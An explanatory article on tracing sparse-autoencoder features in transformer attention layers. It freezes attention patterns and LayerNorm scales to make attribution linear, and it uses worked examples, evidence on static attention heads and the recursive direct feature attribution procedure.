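# Tracing attention-layer features by treating attention as approximately linear

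## What do attention layers and sparse autoencoders compute?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. In language models, much of this work starts from features, which are directions in the model's internal activity that track something a person can recognise, such as "this sentence is a question" or "the text is about pets". When a feature becomes active (it "fires") in the output of an attention layer, the part of the model that carries information from one word to another, tracing methods try to find which earlier parts of the model made it fire. These might be a single component drawing on a single word, or a dozen components drawing on half the prompt. The methods split the feature's activation into a sum of contributions, which is possible because an attention layer is linear once we hold fixed how much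 weight each word gets.

To follow such a trace one needs to know what an attention layer computes and where the features come from.

### The residual stream and the layers around it

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model on which researchers still test many of these methods, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The model looks up a vector for each token in the prompt (the token's embedding) and adds information about its position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest version, this vector has 768 coordinates.

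The residual stream is simply the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). At any depth, one can therefore write the residual stream vector as a sum of terms and know which component produced each one. After the last layer, the model multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score (a logit) for every possible next token.

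Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An MLP layer acts on each token position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by a matrix that maps it into a larger space (four times larger in GPT-2), applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate, and multiplies the result by a second matrix that returns it to its original size. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (Taylor, 2024) shows that the attention pattern is the only object in the network that acts across positions, so only attention layers move information between them.

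Neither kind of layer takes the residual stream raw. A normalisation step called LayerNorm comes first:

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's coordinates, γ and β are learned constants, and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Some newer models use a variant called RMSNorm, which skips subtracting the mean and divides by the root mean square (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). In both versions, the divisor depends on the vector it divides.

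### One attention head, step by step

An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, 12 in each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. When a head updates the residual stream at a token position D (the destination), it can read from any source position S, meaning D itself or any earlier position. The symbol x denotes the residual vector after normalisation.

The head first multiplies the destination's vector by a learned matrix to get a query, q_D = W_Q x_D, and each source's vector by another to get a key, k_S = W_K x_S. These are short vectors, 64 coordinates each in GPT-2. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by the square root of their length, is the attention score of that source:

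score(D,S) = q_D · k_S / √d_head

A function called softmax then converts the scores into weights. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one:

A(D,S) = exp(score(D,S)) / Σ_S′ exp(score(D,S′))

If three sources score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's attention pattern is the table of these weights for all destinations and sources. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight.

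So far nothing has moved. For that the head uses a third matrix, which turns each source's vector into a value, v_S = W_V x_S, and takes the weighted average of the values:

z_D = Σ_S A(D,S) v_S

Each head in the layer produces its own z of 64 coordinates. The layer lays them end to end in one long vector, z_cat (12 × 64 = 768 coordinates in GPT-2 Small), and multiplies it by a last matrix:

attention output = W_O z_cat

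This output is what the layer adds to the residual stream at D.

Each head makes its own addition to the residual stream, even though the layer concatenates the heads' outputs before multiplying them by W_O. Elhage and colleagues show this by splitting W_O into blocks of columns, one per head, which turns the product into a sum, W_O z_cat = Σ_h W_O^h z^h. Implementations keep the concatenated form because one large matrix multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones.

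The same paper distinguishes the QK circuit from the OV circuit, and all the tracing methods rely on this distinction. W_Q and W_K affect only the attention pattern, which determines where the head attends. They do so only through their product, so one can treat them as a single object, the QK circuit. W_V and W_O also act only through their product, the OV circuit, which determines what reaches the destination from a given source once the attention weight is set.

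Elhage and colleagues found a mistake in small one-layer models that illustrates the separation between the QK and OV circuits. Suppose a head helps with two phrases, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It attends back to "keep" from "in" to raise the score of "mind", and from "at" to raise the score of "bay". But the effect of the OV circuit depends only on the source token, which is "keep" in both cases. So the head has to raise both "mind" and "bay" in both places, which also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. No setting of the weights in a single head of this kind avoids the problem, because the QK circuit only controls where the head attends and the OV circuit gets no information about the destination.

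A large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean that much information moved. The weights must add up to one, so even a head with nothing relevant to retrieve puts its weight somewhere, often on the first token of the text. The value vector there tends to be small, so even a large weight on it moves little information. For this reason, Elhage and colleagues prefer to look at attention weights multiplied by the length of the value vector.

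### Induction heads

The best-understood example of heads working together is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has already occurred. Given the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a model with induction heads will favour "sat" as the next word. This requires two heads in different layers.

The first is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the token just before and copies information about that token forward. After it acts on the first "sat", the residual stream there encodes both the word itself and the fact that the preceding word was "cat".

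The induction head comes in a later layer. At the second "cat" its query matches keys that carry the record "the preceding word was *cat*". The key at "sat" does, so the induction head attends to "sat", and its OV circuit copies the identity of that token and raises the score of "sat" as the next word. One position on, the same steps produce "on", and then "the". Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the later head through the key. (A value or a query can pick up an earlier head's output too, and the names V-composition and Q-composition follow the same logic.)

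Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by a behavioural test. They feed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and look for heads that attend to the token that followed the current one last time and make it more probable. Knowledge of English can't help predict random tokens, so a head that passes must be using the repetition. The simplest version of the mechanism involves two heads, but it can involve more. In a correction to their earlier results, Elhage's team reported that two of the induction heads in their two-layer model also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

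### Why single heads make poor units

Most attention heads have more than one function, which makes it hard to explain a model by labeling each head and mapping how the heads connect. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small and judged that the large majority do at least two unrelated things.

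Their clearest case is head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2, counting from zero). It helps the model copy digits that appeared earlier, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predict the string of random-looking characters that follows "pic.twitter.com/". To check this, they used ablation, which means overwriting a component's activation with zeros or its average value and observing the effect. They built a set of texts for each task and ablated the heads of layer 10 one at a time. In both sets, ablating 10.2 worsened the model's predictions more than ablating any other head in the layer.

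A related intervention, activation patching, replaces an activation in one run with the activation that the model produced on a different prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of inserting activations from "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and checking whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Patching is more controlled than ablation because patching between these two prompts changes only which landmark is in question, while zeroing an activation destroys everything it carried, including that the sentence is in English and is about a place.

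Several heads can also each supply part of one signal, in which case inspecting any single head won't reveal it. Researchers therefore wanted a unit smaller than a head but able to span several heads.

### Sparse autoencoders

The same problem had already come up with neurons in MLP layers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes little interference as long as only a few features are present at once.

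If that is right, the features are there to be found, but someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that does it. Its job is to take an activation vector and rewrite it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from a great many examples. It has two halves. The encoder computes how strongly each feature is present:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

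ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The quantity inside the brackets is the feature's pre-activation, and for any feature that fires, the activation equals the pre-activation. (Bricken and colleagues also subtract a constant vector from x first, which is equivalent to changing b_i.) The decoder rebuilds the input by adding up the feature directions d_i, each scaled by its activation. Training penalises the squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version, plus the sum of the activations. The second penalty keeps most features at zero.

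Each feature thus has two vectors that are easy to confuse. The decoder vector d_i is the feature's contribution to the reconstruction. The encoder vector w_i detects the feature, so it is the one to examine when explaining why the feature fired.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), because more powerful algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot read out. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be able to read out about the same features as one. The researchers take no position on whether networks are actually made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact.

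### Features of an attention layer

Kissane and colleagues applied the recipe to attention. Their SAEs take z_cat, the concatenated outputs of all the heads in a layer, and break it up as

z_cat = Σ_i f_i d_i + b + ε

where b is a constant and ε is the error term, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. For most layers of GPT-2 Small the dictionary has 24,576 features, 32 times the number of coordinates in z_cat, and for two layers it has twice as many.

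The SAE is trained on z_cat rather than the layer's actual output, W_O z_cat, because z_cat keeps each head's output separate. The two differ only by a matrix multiplication, so the team expected to find the same features in either. The first 64 coordinates of z_cat belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on, so every encoder and decoder vector divides into blocks that each belong to one head. Multiplying by W_O adds the heads together in a shared space and erases those boundaries. Because a single SAE covers the whole layer, a feature that several heads build jointly can still show up as one feature. Twelve separate SAEs, one per head, would miss it or break it into pieces.

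The dictionaries are usable but far from perfect. To measure how much information they lose, the team replaced the real z_cat with the SAE's reconstruction during a run and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. On their scale, 100% means no damage and 0% means as much damage as zeroing the layer's output. In GPT-2 Small, the SAEs score between 76% (layer 8) and 99% (layer 0), with 3 to 21 features active on an average token. For one layer of Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, the SAE scores 75%, with 90 features active. Zeroing a whole layer is a harsh baseline, as Kissane and colleagues concede, so the percentages are higher than they would be with a gentler one. An explanation in terms of features also leaves out whatever is in the error term, since it belongs to no feature.

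To check whether the features were interpretable, two members of the team examined 30 randomly chosen features per SAE, excluding those that almost never fire, and judged whether each had a clear explanation. On average across the layers of GPT-2 Small, 80% did. The figure for the worst layer was 60%, but with only 30 features its 95% confidence interval runs from about 41% to 77%, so the ranking of layers isn't very reliable. Both raters helped write the paper, and the team acknowledges that such ratings depend heavily on subjective judgement.

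Some of these features correspond closely to the induction mechanism. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found one that they labelled "'board' is next by induction". If "black" was followed by "board" earlier in a text, the feature fires when "black" appears again, and it raises the score of "board" more than that of any other token. The model has hundreds of such features, each for a different next token. Each feature is narrower than an induction head, which applies one general rule to any tokens that repeat. The feature represents a particular piece of content that the layer has just written to a particular position.

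## In what sense is an attention layer linear?

To find out why a feature such as "'board' is next by induction" fired, we want to write its activation as a sum, with one term for each earlier part of the model that might have contributed. A linear function lets us do this because its output for a sum of inputs is the sum of what each input would have produced alone. Formally, a function f is linear if f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) and if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. A function that also adds a constant works nearly as well, since the constant becomes one more term.

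An attention layer is linear in the source vectors if we record its attention pattern on one prompt and treat that pattern as a constant. The source vectors then enter only through the values, and each head takes a weighted average of the values with constant weights, which is a linear operation. Without this step, attention isn't linear, because the source vectors also enter through the keys, which help set the weights. An upstream component that changes both the values and the keys then has effects that multiply.

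### Deriving the linear form

With one term per head h and source position S, the layer's output at destination D is

output_D = Σ_h Σ_S A^h(D,S) W_O^h W_V^h x_S

Once the weights A^h(D,S) are constants, each term is a fixed matrix times x_S.

But x_S is the residual vector after LayerNorm, and earlier components write to the residual stream before LayerNorm. Call the unnormalised vector r_S. Most of what LayerNorm does to it is harmless: subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear steps, and β is a constant. Only the division causes trouble, because the standard deviation σ_S depends on the whole of r_S. So we record σ_S on the prompt as well and hold it fixed. If M is the matrix that subtracts the mean and multiplies by γ, then

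x_S = M r_S / σ_S + β

and the layer's output becomes

output_D = Σ_h Σ_S [A^h(D,S) / σ_S] W_O^h W_V^h M r_S + constant

Everything in front of r_S is now a fixed matrix. The constant combines the β terms and the model's biases, and it is the same for every attention pattern because a head's attention weights always add up to one.

Each r_S is a sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier components, so the expression splits further. For example, at the 100th token of a prompt, the 12 heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small read from 100 positions. Leaving biases aside, the residual stream at each position is a sum of 132 terms (the token embedding, the position embedding, 120 earlier heads and 10 MLP layers). The layer's output is then exactly the sum of 158,400 contributions.

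A feature's pre-activation splits in the same way, because it is linear in z_cat, and for any feature that fires it equals the activation.

The destination's own residual stream appears in the formula only as one of the sources, because a token can attend to itself. It also supplies the query, but the formula includes the effects of the query and keys only through the constants A^h(D,S).

### Where the idea comes from

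In 2021, Elhage and colleagues presented the freezing of attention patterns as a thought experiment in which a model is run twice. The first run saves every head's attention pattern, and the second run replaces each head's pattern with the saved one. In the small models they studied, which have attention layers but no MLP layers, the logits on the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. (The main text leaves out LayerNorm, which an appendix covers.) They credit Dong and colleagues with deriving the same mathematical structure in an earlier analysis of what self-attention can express.

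Their notation for a single head shows why the trick works:

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x

Here x is a table with one vector for each token position. The attention pattern A mixes vectors across positions, and the product W_O W_V transforms each vector separately. Because A and W_O W_V multiply x on different sides, they can be applied in either order.

When two heads are in successive layers and the later head reads the earlier head's output through its values, the pair acts like a single head whose attention pattern is the matrix product of the two patterns. For example, two previous-token heads in a row act like one head that reads from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head.

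They also used frozen patterns to measure how much these virtual heads matter. They recorded all the patterns, then ran the model with the patterns fixed at their recorded values and every head's output replaced by zeros, saving what each head would have written. They then repeated the run, each time replacing the heads' outputs with those saved from the previous run. Each round lets information pass through one more head in sequence, so the improvement in prediction from one round to the next measures what the longer paths add. Because the patterns never change, the comparison leaves out the heads' effects on each other's attention. In their two-layer model, paths through two heads added little, so they concentrated on single heads.

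Kissane and colleagues extended the method to SAE features in 2024. They point out that when attention patterns and LayerNorm are frozen, the residual streams at different token positions, upstream model components, and upstream attention-output features all contribute linearly to an attention-output feature. They have also called attention layers "extremely linear". The phrase is fair in comparison with an MLP layer, which applies a nonlinear function to every coordinate and has no single recorded quantity equivalent to the attention pattern. But it describes only what happens after the pattern is known, because the softmax and the query-key product that produce the pattern are nonlinear.

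*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes freezing as a standard approach and applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models, fixing both the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators.

### Exact for the recorded prompt, approximate for changes

Freezing the attention pattern loses no accuracy on the prompt where we recorded it. The frozen weights are the ones the model used, so the contributions add up to the model's actual activation, apart from rounding. This is an arithmetic identity, so it holds whatever the pattern depends on.

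People usually want an attribution to predict what would happen if a feature were removed, as well as to divide up the activation. But removing a feature might change the attention pattern, which the attribution doesn't account for. If an upstream feature contributes 1.5 to an activation of 2.25, for example, removing it might not leave 0.75.

The product rule gives the size of the gap. For one head, write the activation as Σ A u, where A is the weight on a source token and u is what that token would contribute if it received all the attention. Now change something upstream, so that u becomes u + Δu and A becomes A + ΔA. Multiplying out gives

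change in activation = Σ A Δu + Σ ΔA u + Σ ΔA Δu

The sums run over the source tokens. The term Σ A Δu is the effect of moving different information with the old weights, and the frozen calculation includes only this term. The term Σ ΔA u is the effect of moving the old information with different weights. The last term appears because the weights and the information have both changed.

Taylor states the condition behind this in terms of tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of indices. A product of tensors is linear in each of them separately, so its derivative with respect to one tensor is the product with that tensor removed. This holds only if the tensors are independent, which Taylor takes to exclude tensors that are functions of one another. The attention pattern is a function of the same residual streams that supply the values, but freezing the pattern treats it as a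 constant that doesn't depend on them.

If the upstream change doesn't reach the queries or keys, ΔA is zero, so the omitted terms vanish and the frozen prediction is right (LayerNorm aside). The term Σ ΔA u also vanishes when u is the same for every source token, because the attention weights sum to one before and after the change, so the changes in weight sum to zero. More generally, the size of Σ ΔA u is at most the amount of attention that moves times the gap between the largest and smallest u. If a head shifts 10% of its attention among tokens whose u ranges from 0 to 3, this term adds an error of at most 0.3.

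The frozen attribution also exactly equals the drop in activation from removing the upstream feature while holding the attention pattern and LayerNorm scale fixed. It is therefore a true causal claim about a modified model. Researchers use interventions to test how far it carries over to the original model.

### A worked example

Take one head with two source tokens. Token 1 offers the feature 3 units and token 2 offers nothing, so u = (3, 0). Their attention scores are ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0. The softmax turns these into weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and the activation is

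0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 = 2.25

Suppose an upstream feature g, active at token 1, supplies 2 of the 3 units and all of the score of ln 3. Its frozen attribution is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If we remove g, token 1 has only 1 unit left and both scores are 0, so the head splits its attention evenly. The activation falls from 2.25 to 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, a drop of 1.75.

The three terms of the product rule account for the difference. Moving less information with the old weights changes the output by −0.75 × 2 = −1.5. Moving the old information with the new weights changes it by −0.25 × 3 = −0.75. The joint term is (−0.25) × (−2) = +0.5, because some of the attention that moved away from token 1 would have carried units that are no longer there. The total is −1.75.

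An obvious remedy is to take the full gradient, which lets the softmax respond as well. The gradient is the rate at which the activation changes when we turn g down very slightly, and multiplying that rate by the full size of g gives an estimate for removing it:

0.75 × 2 + 3 × (0.75 × 0.25) × ln 3 ≈ 1.5 + 0.62 = 2.12

This is further from the true 1.75 than the frozen attribution is. The gradient includes the pattern's response but omits the joint term, which has the opposite sign here.

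For tiny changes the ranking reverses. If we turn g down by 1%, the activation falls by about 0.021, as the gradient predicts, while the frozen calculation gives 0.015. Making the change smaller doesn't help, because the frozen calculation omits a first-order effect. Ameisen and colleagues compare their frozen model, only in spirit, to a Taylor approximation, which is accurate near one point and less accurate further away. The frozen model has the right value at the recorded point, but its slope can be wrong even there if an upstream feature affects attention.

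If g supplies only the score and none of the 3 units, its frozen attribution is zero. Removing it still evens out the attention and lowers the activation from 2.25 to 1.5, so its true effect is 0.75. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case of this. They gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". "National" has very little influence on the answer in their graph of contributions, and they hypothesise that it matters mainly through its effect on attention patterns, which the graph omits.

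The gradient does fairly well in the score-only case, with an estimate of 0.62. It does badly when the head already puts nearly all its attention on one token. If token 1's score rises from ln 3 to 6, again supplied entirely by g, the head puts 99.8% of its attention there. A slight change in a score that high barely moves the softmax, so the gradient estimate is only 0.04, yet removing g altogether would reduce the feature by about 1.49. Elhage and colleagues warn about this problem in induction heads. When an induction head attends almost entirely to one token, gradient methods attribute little to the token just before it, even though the head attends there because of the match with that earlier token.

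| What g supplies at token 1 | Frozen attribution | Gradient estimate | True effect of removing g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of the 3 units, none of the score | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 of the 3 units, all of the score (ln 3) | 1.50 | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| None of the units, all of the score (ln 3) | 0 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| None of the units, all of the score (6) | 0 | 0.04 | 1.49 |

### The LayerNorm scale

Holding σ_S fixed introduces the same kind of error. Suppose token 1's 3 units come from an unnormalised 6 divided by σ = 2, and g supplies 4 of the 6. With σ frozen, removing g takes away 4/2 = 2 units and leaves 1. But g also contributes to σ, the spread of the unnormalised vector. If σ falls to 1.25 without g, the remaining 2 becomes 2/1.25 = 1.6, so token 1 loses 1.4 units instead of 2. The product rule applies as before, with 1/σ in place of the attention weight. The total change is the sum of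 −2 from the lost input, +1.8 from the new scale, and −1.2 from the two together.

For σ to fall that far, g would have to account for about 60% of the vector's variance. Removing a component that accounts for 5% of the variance, and is uncorrelated with the rest, lowers σ by only about 2.5%. Removing one feature among dozens should therefore cause a small error, but removing many components at once, or pushing one direction very hard, can cause a large one. In the extreme case, doubling the entire residual vector at a position also doubles σ, so LayerNorm's output doesn't change, but the frozen formula doubles every contribution from that position.

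A change in σ_S rescales everything that comes from position S by the same factor, so those contributions keep their relative order. In their appendix, Elhage and colleagues fold the rest of LayerNorm into the neighbouring weights and treat the scale as a variable weight on every path that passes through it. They note that paths through different layers pass through different scales, which makes the importance of those paths hard to compare. They suggest training models with batch normalisation instead, an older method that would remove this problem because it uses one fixed scale for all inputs after training.

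### Heads whose pattern hardly changes

A frozen attention pattern comes from one prompt. On another prompt, the same head may attend to entirely different positions, and then the linear function we derived no longer applies. But some heads produce nearly the same pattern on every prompt. For those heads, ΔA is close to zero whatever changes upstream, so the frozen attribution also predicts the effect of an intervention well. It's therefore useful to know how many such heads there are.

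In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested how much BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa models rely on attention patterns that depend on the input. All three are families of encoders, which read a whole text at once instead of generating it word by word. The researchers replaced each head's pattern with its average over a set of texts, kept the models' weights unchanged, and trained a small classifier on top to perform six language tasks. With every pattern replaced, performance fell by 8% on average relative to the original. When they replaced only the half of the heads that a selection method found least dependent on their input, there was usually no major drop, and some models improved slightly.

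The average combines tasks that were affected very differently. In the smaller RoBERTa model, the score for labelling parts of speech stayed at 0.93, but the score for judging whether a sentence is grammatical fell from 0.47 to 0.31. Models that performed better to begin with also lost more. These results suggest that fixed patterns are enough for easy tasks and that capable models rely on attention that adapts to the text.

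Models trained from scratch with fixed patterns give similar results. *Deconstructing Attention* (Xue, Moosavi and Aletras, 2025) trained language models of about 500 million parameters whose attention patterns were the same for every input. These models kept more than 92% of the average accuracy of ordinary attention on a set of comprehension tasks. That figure overstates how well they work, because random guessing scores 39.9 on the same average. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. One version, with patterns derived from random vectors, had a perplexity of about 300,000 on Wikipedia text, compared with 993.5 for a model whose tokens couldn't exchange any information.

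The most detailed evidence is from Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*. They wanted to make training more efficient for models that generate text. They measured how much each head's pattern varies across a sample of texts, then replaced the pattern of each of the least variable heads with that head's average pattern. The values are still computed from the current text, so the head still moves information from that text. They then compressed each average pattern into two lists of numbers, one for how strongly the head prefers each absolute position and one for how strongly it prefers each distance back from the current token.

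In a model with 124 million parameters, replacing 25% of the heads halfway through training raised the final perplexity by 0.77%, and replacing 50% raised it by 2.49%. In a model with about a billion parameters the increases were 0.51% and 2.03%. Picking the heads at random instead, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the increase in perplexity when 25% of the heads were replaced.

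Fixed patterns did so little harm in those experiments partly because the models had half of their training left in which to adjust. In one run of the smaller model, the replacement immediately raised perplexity by about 5.1%, and further training reduced the increase to 0.67%. When Li and colleagues replaced 25% of the heads only after training had finished, perplexity rose by 8.2%. Anyone tracing features in an existing model is in the same situation, because the model can't adapt to the simplification.

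A test on Qwen3-4B, an openly available model with four billion parameters, supports the same caution. Replacing 10% of its heads without retraining lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.37 percentage points. Replacing 20% lowered it by 1.79 points, and replacing 30% lowered it by 4.79. Here too, the loss depended heavily on which heads were replaced. When the team ranked heads by a different measure of how much their patterns vary, replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 12.11 points.

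| Model | When the patterns became fixed | Heads replaced | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124M parameters | Halfway through training | 25% | +0.77% perplexity |
| 124M parameters | Halfway through training | 50% | +2.49% perplexity |
| 124M parameters | After training | 25% | +8.2% perplexity |
| 1B parameters | Halfway through training | 25% | +0.51% perplexity |
| Qwen3-4B | After training | 10% | −0.37 points accuracy |
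| Qwen3-4B | After training | 30% | −4.79 points accuracy |

In the small model, most of the selected heads were in the early layers. Across three training runs, the first four of the twelve layers contained 21 to 24 of the 36 selected heads. These heads also spread their attention widely. On average, they put 19.0% of it on the most recent 64 tokens, compared with 40.7% for the other heads (after adjusting for layer), so most of them can't be previous-token heads. They look more like heads that take a broad average of the text so far.

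An induction head's attention pattern is about as far from fixed as a head's can be, since where it attends depends entirely on which tokens repeat. So the heads whose attention a frozen pattern predicts best are probably not the ones people most want to explain. Averages over ordinary text are also weak evidence about rare prompts, because a head could keep nearly the same pattern on almost every prompt and still change it on the one under study.

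### "Linear attention" means something else

Linear attention is the name of a family of architectures, and the word "linear" there refers to computing cost. In ordinary attention every token compares itself with every earlier token, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention replaces the exponential inside the softmax with a simpler function. The weight on a source is proportional to φ(q_D) · φ(k_S), where φ transforms the query and the key separately. The head's output is then

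z_D = [Σ_S (φ(q_D) · φ(k_S)) v_S] / [Σ_S φ(q_D) · φ(k_S)]

Since φ(q_D) is the same in every term of a sum, the model can factor it out. The remaining sum depends only on the sources, so the model can keep a running total and add each new token to it once. The computation now grows in proportion to the length of the text.

Xue and colleagues tested one such design, which replaces the exponential e^s with the first three terms of its series, 1 + s + s²/2. It did best of their simplified variants when used in every layer, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text was still 8.8 higher than standard attention's.

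A linear-attention layer is still not linear in the residual stream, because its attention weights depend on the queries and keys, and the output multiplies those weights by the values. To trace a feature through the layer as described above, one would have to record the weights on a prompt and freeze them, as with softmax attention.

*The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* (Jamil and Kapadia, 2026) uses "linearize" for another operation. The paper splits a head's table of attention scores into a symmetric part, in which two tokens score each other equally, and a part that holds the difference between the two directions. Linearizing a layer means reducing both parts to a very simple form without retraining. When Jamil and Kapadia did this to a standard 125-million-parameter model one layer at a time, starting from the first, perplexity rose from 29.6 to 41.7 after three layers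 and to 168.4 after all twelve. This large increase has no bearing on frozen patterns, because the procedure changes the scores that the model computes on the prompt, whereas freezing keeps the weights the model actually used.

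## How is a feature traced to heads, tokens and earlier components?

Freezing the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales turns a feature's activation into a sum that can have more than 100,000 terms. That is too many to read, so Kissane and colleagues split the activation in stages. At each stage, they group the terms into a short list of totals, such as one per head or source token, and then break down only one total of interest. They call a single split direct feature attribution (DFA) and the repeated procedure recursive direct feature attribution (RDFA).

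### The procedure

The trace starts with a prompt and a feature i that fires in attention layer L at destination D. The researcher runs the model once on the prompt and saves every attention pattern, LayerNorm scale, residual stream vector and z_cat. All later steps are arithmetic on these saved values and the weights.

Begin with the heads. The feature's encoder vector w_i has one block per head, so its dot product with z_cat is a sum of shorter ones:

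w_i · z_cat = Σ_h w_i^h · z^h

Nothing has to be frozen yet to trace a feature to heads, because the encoder takes z_cat directly as input. This step is needed only because the SAE covers a whole layer. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) studies the output features of individual heads, so it does not need this step.

Next, split each head's output by source position. The output is a weighted average of value vectors, so with the pattern frozen, the contribution of head h reading from source S is

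c(h,S) = A^h(D,S) × (w_i^h · v_S^h)

These numbers form a grid with a row for each head and a column for each token. Each row sums to that head's contribution, and each column sums to that token's total over all heads, which is the total RDFA uses. Even a token with a large attention weight contributes nothing if its value vector is at right angles to w_i^h.

A source position isn't the same thing as an input word. By layer 10, the residual stream at "is" holds information that earlier layers brought there from other words, and DFA credits all of it to "is". (*DePass* (2025) divides a feature's activation among the prompt's tokens. For a feature labelled "simplicity in context", it traces the activation on words such as "yet" largely to the word "simple".)

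To find out what the position held, RDFA uses a second set of SAEs, which Joseph Bloom, one of the paper's authors, had trained on GPT-2 Small's residual stream. They rewrite the residual vector at S as

r_S = Σ_k g_k e_k + b′ + ε′

where g_k is the activation of residual feature k, e_k is its direction, b′ is a constant and ε′ is this SAE's own error term. With the LayerNorm scale σ_S frozen as well, residual feature k contributes

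C_k = g_k × Σ_h [A^h(D,S) / σ_S] w_i^h · W_V^h M e_k

to the attention feature we started with, where M is again the matrix for the linear part of LayerNorm. The sum is the amount that one unit of feature k adds. Putting ε′ in place of g_k e_k gives the contribution of the error term, which has to stay in the list or the entries won't add up.

Now pick a residual feature and find out which components produced it. Its encoder vector, w′_k, reads the residual stream, so their dot product has one term for each earlier component:

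w′_k · r_S = w′_k · embedding + w′_k · position + Σ_l w′_k · attn_l + Σ_l w′_k · mlp_l

Here l runs over the layers before L, and all outputs are at position S. For layer 10 there are 22 terms: two embeddings, ten attention layers and ten MLP layers. This step needs no freezing either, because the residual SAE reads the stream before LayerNorm.

If one of the large terms is an attention layer, replace that layer's z_cat with its own SAE features. Feature j, with activation f_j and direction d_j, contributes

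f_j × (w′_k · W_O d_j)

The matrix W_O appears because d_j is a direction in z_cat, while w′_k is applied to the residual stream. The trace can continue from any one of these features by treating S as the new destination and repeating the steps from the split by head. Each round moves to an earlier layer and to the same or an earlier position, so the procedure must end.

When we split a residual feature, the parts add up to that feature's pre-activation, not to the activation of the original attention feature. Multiplying each part by C_k / g_k gives its contribution to the original feature. For example, if a residual feature has an activation of 6 (g_k) and contributes 0.3 (C_k) to the original feature, an upstream attention feature that supplies 2 of the 6 contributes 0.1 to the original.

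Each pass through a residual feature also crosses a ReLU. The split covers the features that fired and omits those that didn't, so a component that kept some feature from firing never shows up. We can avoid this by skipping the residual features. Since the frozen layer is linear in r_S, an upstream attention feature j contributes

f_j × Σ_h [A^h(D,S) / σ_S] w_i^h · W_V^h M W_O d_j

directly to feature i. This formula involves one SAE fewer, and so one error term fewer, but it doesn't tell us what kind of information the position held.

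### Attributing features to heads from the weights

A feature can also be assigned to heads without any prompt. Kissane and colleagues cut its decoder vector d_i into one block per head and compare the lengths of the blocks:

share of head h = ‖d_i^h‖ / Σ_h′ ‖d_i^h′‖

If a layer had three heads whose blocks had lengths 3, 1 and 1, their shares would be 60%, 20% and 20%. The idea is that each head's block reconstructs the part of the feature that comes from that head.

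The team used this weight-based head attribution to survey all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they took the ten features with the largest shares attributed to it and looked for a common theme. They call the method a rough heuristic. If a head has one prominent role and several minor ones, its top ten features may show only the prominent one. A common theme is therefore only weak evidence that a head has a single role, though a list of unrelated features is decent evidence that it has several. The ranking also favours features that rely on a single head, so it misses whatever several heads do together.

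DFA by head and the weight-based shares can conflict. In a two-layer model, the team studied a feature that fires in questions starting with "Which". Head 5 played an important part in activating it according to DFA, but not according to the decoder weights. The team described this as an anomaly that they didn't fully understand.

DFA and the weight-based share can disagree because DFA multiplies the encoder block by the head's actual output, while the weight-based share uses only the length of the decoder block, and training doesn't force the two blocks to match. A head with a short decoder block can therefore dominate the DFA if its encoder block is long or its output is large. It is unknown whether this happened with head 5. DFA is better for explaining why a feature fired on a given prompt, because it splits up the number that determines whether the feature fires. The weight-based share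 is more useful for searching through thousands of features quickly.

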